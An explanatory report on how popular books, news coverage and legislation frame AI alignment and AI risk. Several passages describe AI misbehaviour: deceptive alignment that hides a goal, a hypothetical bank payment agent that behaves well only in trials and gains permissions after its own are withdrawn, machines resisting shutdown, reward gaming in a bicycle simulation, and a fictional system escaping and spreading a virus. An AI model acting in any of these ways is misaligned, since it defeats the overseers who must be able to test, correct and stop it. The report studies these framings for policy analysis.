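# Popular Books, Media Coverage and What Legislators Understand by AI Alignment

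## What alignment means and how AI risk is framed

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Researchers took it up because they worried that a future system more capable than people might pursue some other goal and be impossible to correct or switch off. Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, the subject has reached the general public through books, news, television and podcasts, and legislators now use some of its vocabulary in speeches and bills.

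One view is that the technical problem of alignment never reached legislators, because popular accounts show AI risk as people and institutions behaving badly with AI, and legislators have absorbed that picture. By 2026, bills on loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system) had become common enough to cast doubt on this view. Judging it requires clear terms, since "alignment" has two meanings in politics and writers on AI risk describe at least three different dangers.

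### Two senses of "alignment"

The technical sense of "AI alignment" came first. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) trace the phrase to about 2016 and to research on how to keep very capable future systems from taking control. Companies later applied it to existing language models. In 2022 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers were not aligned with their users. Both uses concern whether a system does what somebody meant it to do, though the failures range from a rude answer to a machine takeover.

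In the values sense, alignment means that AI output or AI policy agrees with a stated set of values, such as a nation's, a party's or a company's. A system can be aligned in one sense but not the other. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wanted, is aligned in the technical sense, but a critic who blames it for polarising the public can still call it misaligned with social values. Conversely, a chatbot might give answers that match a country's declared values in every test while pursuing a goal nobody gave it and hiding that goal until people can no longer interfere. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

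Expert definitions often cover both senses. More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) to inform governments, and its glossary describes alignment as a tendency to use capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". Those humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, cited in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), distinguishes five possible targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A system that follows an instruction exactly may still harm the interests of the person who gave it. Alignment researchers often leave "values" undefined, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026).

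Definitions of alignment are so broad that a politician's single sentence about aligned AI can satisfy people who want different things. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, proposed a framework for AI legislation. Senate Democrats' *SAFE Innovation Framework*, the one-page summary, included the objective to "require that AI systems align with our democratic values at their core". An alignment researcher can take this to mean that an AI system's goals must be the ones people chose, while a campaign lawyer can read it as a rule about the system's output, such as no fabricated footage of candidates.

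The prepared text of the speech, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, favours the lawyer's reading. Schumer warned that algorithms without "our values" could "be used to undermine our democratic foundations", which assumes a user with bad intentions. His list of planned expert forums put alignment in one session with transparency and explainability, and "doomsday scenarios" in another. He came closest to the technical problem when he named "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" among the dangers of AI, but he didn't use the word "alignment" in that sentence.

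The ambiguity causes practical problems. Jha and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which mentions "alignment with human intent" without separating the meanings, although an audit for demographic bias needs different methods from an audit for a system's ability to copy itself. The aims can also conflict. Stopping chatbots from inventing facts would please people who worry about misinformation, but it might trouble people who worry about takeover, because it also makes them more competent. Such conflicts may be rare in practice, and Jha and colleagues grant that some measures, such as filtering training data or testing by outsiders, can serve several aims. But they argue that an official who does not know which aim is at stake may still order the wrong test.

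### Frames and agendas

A frame presents an issue by emphasising some aspects and leaving others out. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) writes that frames do up to four things: define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In the "cold war" frame of American news, the problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side. Entman also describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. When they described a disease programme as saving 200 of 600 people, 72 percent of participants chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, 22 percent did.

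Agenda setting is the influence of media attention on which issues the public or politicians treat as important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw gave the idea its first empirical support during the 1968 US presidential campaign. Weiss (2009) recounts in *Agenda-Setting Theory* that they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most. They also measured how much space, time and prominence newspapers, newsmagazines and television news gave to each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the media's almost perfectly.

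Later matches were usually weaker and depended on the audience. McCombs reports in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that the correlation between voters' priorities and television's was only +0.05 among voters with little need for guidance on a topic, but +0.55 among those who found the topic relevant and felt unsure about it. A legislator who must vote on AI without understanding it resembles the unsure voter, which is some reason to expect popular accounts to matter in parliaments. The evidence is indirect, though, because the figures describe voters, and legislators have staff, lobbyists and witnesses to guide them.

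### Three framings of AI risk

In the misuse framing, the harm comes from people who use a working AI system for bad ends, such as fraud or weapons. In the institutional-harm framing, it comes from companies or governments that build or deploy biased, faulty, intrusive or exploitative systems. In the loss-of-control framing, it comes from an AI system that people cannot stop from pursuing goals nobody intended. Loss of control requires a highly capable AI system, whereas a biased policing tool does harm because it works poorly.

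"AI ethics" usually covers both misuse and institutional harm, but centres on institutional harm. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harms, and it came to focus on principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from AI ethics with 1,780 from AI safety, the field to which most research on loss of control belongs. Racial disparity, injustice and the lack of recourse against automated decisions were concerns only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk only in the safety papers. Part of this contrast may reflect the choice of sources, since the ethics papers came from two conferences and the safety papers largely from a list of laboratories and individual researchers.

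AI ethics covers more than misuse. An employer whose hiring software marks down women may be using it as intended. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found growing attention to malicious use in both AI ethics and AI safety. A senator who worries that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a virus may well have learned this from AI safety researchers and still not know about loss of control.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field. They write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. A journalist or legislative aide who consults only one expert is therefore likely to hear only one of these framings.

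Part of the disagreement over AI risk is about who is to blame. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports a charge by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the AI industry, that talk of misaligned AI as a danger to human survival helps companies evade accountability. In Entman's terms, their complaint concerns the cause, because blaming the machine may draw attention away from its maker. Jha and colleagues see the disagreement as one about facts. They reason that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must find it implausible.

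Official categories do not follow these lines exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, alongside fabricated information and flawed code, so a reader could take loss of control for an extreme kind of product defect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without a machine seizing power.

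### One bank, three laws

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little or no human supervision, make payments. The agent then moves $4 million from customers' accounts to the wrong places.

In the misuse version of the story, a thief hid false instructions in an invoice, and an AI agent that otherwise works well read the invoice and paid. The obvious remedy is a criminal penalty, perhaps a new offence or a longer sentence for fraud committed with AI. Judging by its title, the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, which appears in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), takes this approach.

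The institutional-harm version of the story is about the bank. Managers bought a cheap agent, skipped the trials and ignored complaints. The agent confuses customers who have similar names, most of the victims come from one immigrant community, and no employee has the authority to reverse a payment. The remedies that fit this version are independent audits and liability. A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* would require claimants in a design-defect case to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, unless the product's design was manifestly unreasonable. They could use circumstantial evidence of the defect if that type of harm ordinarily results from product defects.

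In the loss-of-control version there is no thief, and the bank followed every procedure. The developer trained the agent to keep the bank's reserves above a target, and the agent learned to do so by any route open to it. It behaved well in trials because it could tell them from real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this ability has become more common in current models. By the time staff withdrew the agent's permissions, it had obtained others. Imprisoning someone or paying compensation would not stop the agent, so the remedy has to be testing before release and a power to shut the system down.

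American legislators have drafted both kinds of measure. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require the largest developers to publish plans for identifying and managing the most severe risks of their models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists triggers that include a loss-of-control event, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million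 in damage. The bank's $4 million loss is far below that sum, so its case would probably count only as a loss-of-control event, and only if the agent ran on a model powerful enough for the Act to cover.

A real case could fit all three versions if a thief exploited a flaw in an agent, the bank had ignored that flaw, and the agent then resisted correction. Bills also mix framings. A June 2026 amendment on the website of the House Rules Committee (2026) covers both help with building weapons and "loss of operational control over critical infrastructure" in a single definition of AI security risk. The quoted phrase refers to losing control of a power grid or a water system, whoever or whatever the cause. Anyone who sorts bills by framing has to read each clause and consider the remedy as well as the vocabulary.

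### Four tests of influence

A senator may read a bestseller about AI and later sponsor a shutdown bill for unrelated reasons. Showing that a book or programme shaped a legislator's view requires evidence that the legislator encountered it, that their view changed afterwards, that they used its wording or proposed its remedy, and that other sources explain the result less well.

Good evidence that a legislator has encountered a book or program is dated and specific to that person, such as a senator quoting the book at a hearing or an aide recalling handing it over. Sales figures and audience ratings show only that many people had the chance to encounter it. Showing that a legislator's view changed requires statements from before and after, or surveying the same legislators twice with the same questions. A single interview records the legislator's current view, but only a memory of the earlier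 one.

The evidence for carry-over comes from comparing popular accounts with what legislators say and write. A phrase as common as "align with our values" could have many sources, so a shared unusual definition or particular remedy is stronger evidence. Content analysis, the sorting of texts or broadcasts into defined categories and counting them, can show what popular accounts emphasise, but that is only one side of the comparison. Entman cautions that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. Opinion polls are weaker evidence still, because they measure voters, whose fears reach legislators only indirectly.

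Experiments can account for exposure, change and rival sources together because the researcher randomly assigns what each participant reads. But the participants are usually members of the public, and the experiments measure their answers to a questionnaire. Studying a named legislator requires tracing the case through letters, drafts, interviews and dates.

Other possible influences are the hardest to rule out. Schumer's framework followed months of talks with more than 100 developers, executives, scientists, advocates and others, any of whom could have supplied its language. Events are another possible influence. Weiss describes Everett Rogers and James Dearing's argument that a major event, such as an earthquake, can push the same issue up the agendas of the media, the public and policymakers without any of them influencing the others.

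The AI Kill Switch Act poses this difficulty. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026. POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that this was days after OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. That incident could explain the bill without any author's influence. However, the drafting stamp on the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13. Unless the drafters already knew of the incident by then, the incident can explain when the bill appeared and how much attention it received, but not why they began to write it.

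## What the best-known books say the danger is

Popular books have far more room than news items or speeches to explain why an AI system might be hard to control. Twelve well-known books on AI risk published between 2014 and 2025 together cover all three framings.

Six of the best-known books are mainly about institutional harm: Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), Joy Buolamwini's *Unmasking AI* (2023), Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), and *The AI Con* (2025) by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, and *The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, are about misuse and state power. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's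 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) are about losing control of AI. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is harder to place, because it uses the term in its title for both biased software and machines that escape control.

| Book by | Who or what causes the harm | Mechanism | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil | Schools, courts, employers and lenders that rely on secret scores | Poor stand-in measures, wide use, no appeal | Audits, a professional oath, stronger laws |
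| Noble | Google and its advertising business | Search results that repeat racist and sexist stereotypes | Regulation, publicly funded search |
| Crawford | Technology companies and states | Extraction of minerals, labour and data | Refusal of some uses; joint labour, climate and data campaigns |
| Buolamwini | Companies and agencies that deploy face recognition | Unrepresentative data, surveillance without consent | Audits, consent, bans on some uses |
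| Hao | OpenAI and its rivals | A race for scale that uses up data, cheap labour, water and power | Transparency, labour rights, smaller systems |
| Bender and Hanna | Companies that oversell AI and employers who buy it | Poor substitutes for workers and public services | Refusal, ridicule, unions, regulation |
| Suleyman | Anyone with cheap access to AI and biotechnology; repressive states | Rapid spread of powerful tools | Ten steps towards containment |
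| Kissinger and co-authors | Rival governments and their armed forces | Decisions too fast or opaque for leaders to follow | Limits on weapons, talks, human authority |
| Christian | Designers whose data or objectives miss what they mean | Biased predictions, perverse behaviour | Fairness and safety research |
| Bostrom | A superintelligence with the wrong goal | Pursuit of resources, resistance to shutdown | A solution to control before anyone builds it |
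| Russell | A machine with a fixed objective | Literal pursuit of an incomplete goal | Machines that are unsure what people want |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence, and those racing to build it | Training that produces goals nobody chose | A worldwide halt |

### O'Neil and the fired teacher

O'Neil, a mathematician who once worked at a hedge fund, begins with Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, D.C. Wysocki's principal and her pupils' parents thought highly of her, but in 2011 the school district fired her along with 205 other teachers whose scores fell below a threshold. Half of Wysocki's evaluation came from an algorithm designed by a consultancy. It compared pupils' test results from one year to the next in an attempt to estimate how much of the change was due to the teacher.

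O'Neil argues that a class of 25 or 30 pupils is far too small for such an estimate. The earlier test results may also have been false. Many of Wysocki's pupils arrived with excellent reading scores but struggled with simple sentences. Journalists later found an unusually high number of erased answers on tests at 41 schools in the district, including one that had sent Wysocki many of her pupils. Teachers there could earn bonuses of up to $8,000 for good results and lose their jobs over bad ones. If some of them had corrected the answers, an honest teacher the following year would seem to have made the same children worse. A district official called the erasures "suggestive" but said the evidence was not conclusive and that Wysocki had been treated fairly.

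The district also had no way to find out that it was wrong. The algorithm labelled 206 teachers as failures, the district dismissed them, and their absence then looked like proof that the system worked. O'Neil contrasts this with baseball models. Their data is public and measures the game itself, and new results correct their predictions every day.

Her other main example in the opening chapters is the LSI–R, a questionnaire used to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. At least 24 US states used it when she wrote, and judges in some of them consulted the scores in sentencing. Its questions cover when the prisoner first had contact with the police and whether friends or relatives have criminal records. Someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood will therefore score worse than someone from a comfortable suburb who committed the same crime. A high score can lead to a longer sentence.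 The prisoner then spends more years among criminals and comes home with a record that makes work harder to find. If he reoffends, the prediction counts as a success, even though it helped cause the crime.

O'Neil calls a model a "weapon of math destruction" if it is opaque, operates on a large scale and does damage. Her cases seldom involve an attacker, although the word "weapon" suggests one. The philosopher Owen King notes in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a review for Loyola University Chicago, that the damage is typically accidental. O'Neil made a similar point on the podcast SuperDataScience in 2026. In *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, she said that powerful people in technology are products of a bad system and that "You don't need bad guys." "People and institutions behaving badly" is thus a rough description of her argument. Some of her institutions are greedy and others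 mean well, but they never check whether their scores are right.

The Wysocki case is an alignment failure in the technical sense. The district wanted to keep good teachers, but the algorithm selected for rising test scores, which cheating could produce. Much of the research on control starts from the same gap between a measured target and the real aim. But here the district could have switched off its algorithm at any time. O'Neil asks why it did not, and her answer concerns secrecy, cost and the weak position of the people being scored.

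O'Neil's remedies follow from that answer. She asks for an oath for data scientists, independent audits, and stronger laws on credit, employment and health data. "The technology already exists. It's only the will we're lacking," she writes, in lines quoted in Scientific American's review, *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Her experience since then suggests that voluntary audits are not enough. She founded an auditing firm in 2016, expecting employers to hire it for fear of breaking discrimination law, but she told SuperDataScience that she soon found they weren't so worried. She now also supplies statistical evidence for lawsuits against technology companies.

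### Other books on companies and states

Noble and Buolamwini both start from a personal encounter with a faulty product. Noble searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography at the top of the results. She blames a company that sells advertising and holds a near-monopoly on search, so a better ranking formula would not satisfy her. Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that face-tracking software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru later tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. More varied training photographs can narrow that gap, but Buolamwini still wants limits on face recognition because an accurate system can do more harm than a faulty one when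 police use it.

Crawford and Hao look at what it takes to build AI. Crawford visits a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse, and describes AI as an industry that extracts minerals, labour and personal data. Hao's history of OpenAI covers Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for low pay, and communities in South America that objected to the water demands of data centres. In both books, the harm occurs even if the finished system does exactly what its developer wants.

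Hao also writes about OpenAI employees who feared a rogue superintelligence. She treats their belief as one reason the company rushed to build larger models, because people who think the technology is inevitable and dangerous want to be the first to have it. Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, go further and treat warnings of extinction as a form of advertising, since they make the product sound more powerful than it is. Readers of these two books learn that some people worry about loss of control, but the worry is presented as a fact about Silicon Valley.

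*The Coming Wave* is mainly about misuse. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, worries that AI and synthetic biology will become so cheap that small groups can do what only states could do before, such as engineering a pandemic. Governments might respond with total surveillance, which he regards as another disaster. He thinks superintelligence has drawn too much attention, yet the first of his ten proposed steps is a large programme of technical safety research to keep AI systems under control.

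Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, wrote *The Age of AI* with a former head of Google and a computer scientist. They fear that armies will hand decisions to AI systems that act faster than commanders can think and for reasons nobody can reconstruct, and that two rival powers will start a war by accident as a result. In this scenario, people lose control by giving it to systems that have no aims of their own. They model their remedy on nuclear arms control.

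### Christian's single word for bias and control

Christian defines the alignment problem broadly. A review of *The Alignment Problem* in a psychiatry and law journal quotes him as asking how models can "capture our norms and values, understand what we mean or intend" and do what people want. This definition covers both senses of alignment. In his own description of the book, he refers to "ethical and potentially existential risks" that arise when systems do not do what people want or expect.

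Christian explained why he chose this approach in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that Bostrom had pulled a fire alarm about long-term danger and O'Neil had pulled one about present-day ethics. He wanted to write about the people who answered the alarms, and he suspected that they were working on the same project. About half of the researchers he spoke to agreed.

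His case rests on the examples. A summary of the book, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, appears on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical researchers. It reproduces his account of a program that learned from hospital records which pneumonia patients were in danger. The program classed patients with asthma as low-risk and fit to go home. Fewer asthmatics did die, because doctors knew asthma was dangerous and often put them straight into intensive care. The program would have taken that care away. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, realised that his more accurate neural network must have learned the same rule in a form nobody could read. The hospital project did not use the network.

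In another example, Danish researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. Reaching the goal by chance was so unlikely that they added points for any progress towards it. As Christian told Wiblin and Harris, the program learned to ride in circles as fast as possible. It earned points on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half. Subtracting points for moving away fixes this, but designers often fix one such loophole only to find another.

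In both failures, the builders used a measurable quantity in place of what they wanted, and the system did well on that quantity without doing what they wanted. Christian groups these failures with software that scores defendants and with hypothetical machines that would resist being switched off. His book explains unusually well why misalignment happens, but it says less about why some misalignment would be irreversible. The two failures are easy to stop, since a hospital can discard a bad program and a programmer can shut down a bicycle simulation.

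Christian discusses Russell and his colleagues' technical answer to the problem of machines that might resist being switched off. A machine that is certain of its goal would treat a person reaching for the off switch as an obstacle, but one that is uncertain what people want would treat the same gesture as evidence that it has made a mistake, and so would have a reason to let them proceed. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, he points out that people can also press the switch by accident. A driver might knock the autopilot's off button with an elbow while reaching for a drink, and a car that obeyed would crash. A machine that may overrule accidental commands needs some model of human error, and it could wrongly treat a deliberate command as an accident.

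A drawback of the broad definition became clear later in the same interview. Christian said that climate change and inequality were alignment problems too, since societies had pursued profit or economic growth and left other things out of the target. His host, Robert Wiblin, objected that people have known about climate change for a long time, and that competition between people stops them from solving it, not ignorance or a lack of technology. The objection is strong. Once "alignment" covers every institution that pursues the wrong target, a reader can accept all of Christian's argument and conclude that the solution is better government.

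Readers have taken different things from the book. O'Neil praised its survey of research on fairness, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded an organisation concerned with extinction risk, also praised the book. *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, treats it as a cautionary tale for supporters of autonomous weapons. A politician who knew only the title, and not the technical problem Christian explains, could use "alignment" for almost any complaint about AI.

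### The books on control

Bostrom, a philosopher, argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have a trivial or strange aim. Whatever the aim, more resources would help the system achieve it, and being switched off would prevent it from doing so. His famous example is a machine told to make paperclips that turns the whole planet into them. Such a machine might cooperate while it is weak, because rebellion would fail, and attack people once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom therefore wants researchers to work out how to limit a superintelligence or shape its motives before anyone creates one.

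Ben Garfinkel, who worked at the institute Bostrom directed, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* convincing. He particularly doubts its assumption that one system will leap far ahead of all others. If progress is gradual, developers will see smaller failures first and have a chance to learn from them.

Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gives a narrower diagnosis. He blames the usual method of building AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and it does everything possible to achieve it. King Midas, who starved after getting exactly what he asked for, illustrates the problem. Russell proposes instead machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. In *Human Compatible*,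 he also spends a chapter on misuse, covering surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, before presenting the technical solution.

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Their argument begins with how companies make modern AI. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers and run a process that repeatedly nudges those numbers towards better results on examples. They do not write out the system's behaviour as they would in ordinary software, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as "grown, not crafted". The engineers can read every number, but they can't tell from the numbers what the system will pursue.

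They then argue that training a system to produce a result does not make it pursue that result. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from what natural selection favored. Similarly, an AI system that learned to be helpful in training might turn out to pursue something that coincided with helpfulness during training but no longer does. They expect such drives to become stronger as companies train systems to finish long and difficult tasks, since persistence despite obstacles is part of what the companies want.

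In their account, a superintelligence would cause human extinction without hating humans. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the writer Cal Newport, a critic, quotes Yudkowsky's usual comparison to builders who put up a skyscraper over an ant heap without trying to kill the ants. A superintelligence would want energy and materials for its own purposes, and people would be in the way or might build a rival. The middle of the book illustrates this with a story about a fictional AI system called Sable, which escapes from its developer, spreads in secret and releases an engineered virus. The authors present the story as one possible route to extinction and do not claim to know the real one.

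The last step explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect engineers to fail. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods must work the first time on one that is strong enough, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair.

Their remedy is an international treaty that would put all powerful computing hardware under supervision, with a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They would also outlaw research that makes AI more efficient. Governments would have to be ready to destroy an illegal data centre, by air strike if necessary. MIRI has published a draft treaty in the book's online supplements. A legislator could adopt this programme while knowing almost nothing about training or neural networks. The legislator would only need to believe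 that companies and countries are racing towards a disaster, which is how the publisher's summary begins.

Even sympathetic readers question the title's confidence. In *Book Review*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong explains that "it" means superintelligence built under roughly present conditions and with roughly current techniques, and would add "probably" before "dies". Newport complains of "sloppy thinking or hyperbole" in the case Yudkowsky makes in interviews. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that even if a superintelligence emerged, there would still be several checkpoints before extinction, each of which would be a warning that the risk had become more pressing.

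Garfinkel's doubt and the *Noema* argument both depend on people receiving warnings in time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect either no warnings or misleading ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models increasingly tell tests from real use, which gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support, at least where a warning would have to come from a system's behaviour in a test. The finding does not show that current systems have hidden goals, and many more steps would have to follow before a model that recognises a test could cause everyone's death.

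### How far the books reached

Yudkowsky and Soares's book has the best-documented bestseller ranking. In autumn 2025 it was seventh on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to a LessWrong post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. An archived list for the week of October 5, The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), also has it eighth, as a new entry. Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, about smartphones and children's mental health, was one place above it, in its 78th week on the list.

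A list position ranks a book's sales against its competitors' in one week but doesn't give the number of copies sold. The LessWrong post also celebrates the placing as something "a large part of this community tried really hard to get to happen", so some of the early buyers already agreed with the authors. One commenter was puzzled that a bestseller had so few reviews on Amazon.

The sales evidence for the other books is weaker still. The host of SuperDataScience calls *Weapons of Math Destruction* a "mega bestseller" but gives no figures. Christian's page lists prizes and a first place in a *New York Times* ranking of books about AI, but no sales figures. The remaining nine have no reliable sales totals. It is therefore impossible to say whether more people have read about biased algorithms or about superintelligence.

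Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling warning about AI did not keep the subject in the public eye. In March 2026, six months after the book came out, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Soares by remarking that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

### Whether popular books leave out control

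The claim that popular accounts omit the technical problem is false of these twelve books. Bostrom, Russell, and Yudkowsky and Soares make it their subject, Christian devotes much of his book to it, and Suleyman puts technical safety first among his remedies. The topic was not a late addition, since *Superintelligence* came out two years before *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, since eight of the twelve books place the danger chiefly in what companies, governments or other people do with AI. The count is only a rough guide, because twelve famous titles are not a random sample of what the public reads, and one book read by a well-placed aide may matter more than the other eleven.

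Which dangers a reader learns about also depends on who recommends the books. The Center for AI Safety's *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters* has a short reading list that includes books by Bostrom and by Yudkowsky and Soares, but none of the six on institutional harm. On the recommendation site Five Books, whose page *Artificial Intelligence/AI Books* dates from November 2026, one selection includes O'Neil and Noble but none of the books on control. Another includes both Crawford and Russell, and the first five titles on the page include books by Hao and by Yudkowsky and Soares. An aide could easily read two or three well-regarded books and see only one side, though a mixed selection is no harder to find.

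Critics of extinction talk think the control books are themselves harmful. Noema warns that attention to a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. *The Devil You Don't Know*, Comment's review of O'Neil, makes the same complaint about films such as *Terminator 3*, because data systems "don't need sentience to do harm". The *Position Paper* from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects that superintelligence gets too much of it.

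This argument is about attention, and it could be correct even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger of AI. It assumes that concern for one danger reduces concern for another, which researchers can test by experiment. The books offer little evidence for that assumption. Russell and Christian cover present harms at length, and Christian found researchers on both sides who thought the technical work overlapped.

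Safety writers reply that books on ethics treat AI as a mere tool. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 2* argues that modern AI is not "just another tool", because it breaks assumptions that are safe for handcrafted software. If that is right, asking who deployed a system and for whose profit will miss cases where the deployer did nothing wrong and still cannot stop the system.

The reply mostly fails against O'Neil. A prison questionnaire that adds up points is a tool, and she told SuperDataScience that an algorithm can be terrifying even if it is no more than a flow chart, provided it is secret, unaccountable and impossible to avoid. She also considers the full automation of digital work implausible, so her picture of the future hardly includes the machines that worry MIRI. The reply is stronger against *The AI Con*, in which Bender and Hanna described large language models in 2025 as machines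 for producing text. Companies now connect such models to bank accounts, email and computer code and let them act for hours at a time. Someone who knew AI only from that book would be ready to ask who profits from an agent and whose job it replaces, but would have little reason to ask whether its operator could shut it down.

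## What news, television and podcasts emphasise

News articles about the harms of AI deal mostly with jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination. Loss of control gets much less attention in them than in the best-known books, a third of which discuss it at length. In the largest count, about one in fourteen articles that reported a harm mentioned a threat to human existence. That count covers written news up to October 2024, and there is much less evidence on television and podcasts.

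### How researchers counted the harms

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news from 27 countries. They searched GDELT, a database that indexes online news around the world, for 41 terms connected with AI. The search returned the addresses of about 1.2 million articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. To exclude company and technical blogs, the researchers kept only articles from national news outlets, and only from outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. This left 163,314 articles. Their software could retrieve 42,853 of them, about 26 percent, because paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links blocked the rest.

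GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, then checked whether each article described an effect of AI on people or society, summarised every negative effect in one sentence, and placed each summary in a category. It found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles.

Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand to set up the categories and check the model's work. They started with a list of risks that other scholars had compiled from government and company policies. They had to add 16 categories, including existential risk, for dangers that appeared in the news but not on the list.

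Allaham and colleagues count an article towards a category if it mentions at least one harm of that kind. For example, a newspaper article might report that thieves cloned a woman's voice to rob her parents, and end with a professor's worry that machines will one day overrule people. It would count once under societal risks, which include deception, and once under existential risks, although nearly all of it is about the theft. Unlike McCombs and Shaw in their study of agenda setting, Allaham and colleagues don't measure how much space or prominence a harm gets.

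### Existential risk in 27 countries

Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6 percent mentioned societal risks, most often economic harm (about a quarter of all articles) and deception or manipulation, especially in politics (18.5 percent). Legal and rights-related risks, chiefly privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 percent. Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI or losing human contact, appeared in 14.2 percent. Content safety risks appeared in 8.29 percent. Examples include sexual deepfakes and the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom a chatbot called Sarai encouraged to kill the Queen.

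Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles, or about 1,180. This category, the closest to the loss-of-control framing, covers human extinction, AI that acts against human interests, and loss of control over AI systems that ends in war. Only environmental risks were rarer, at 1.86 percent.

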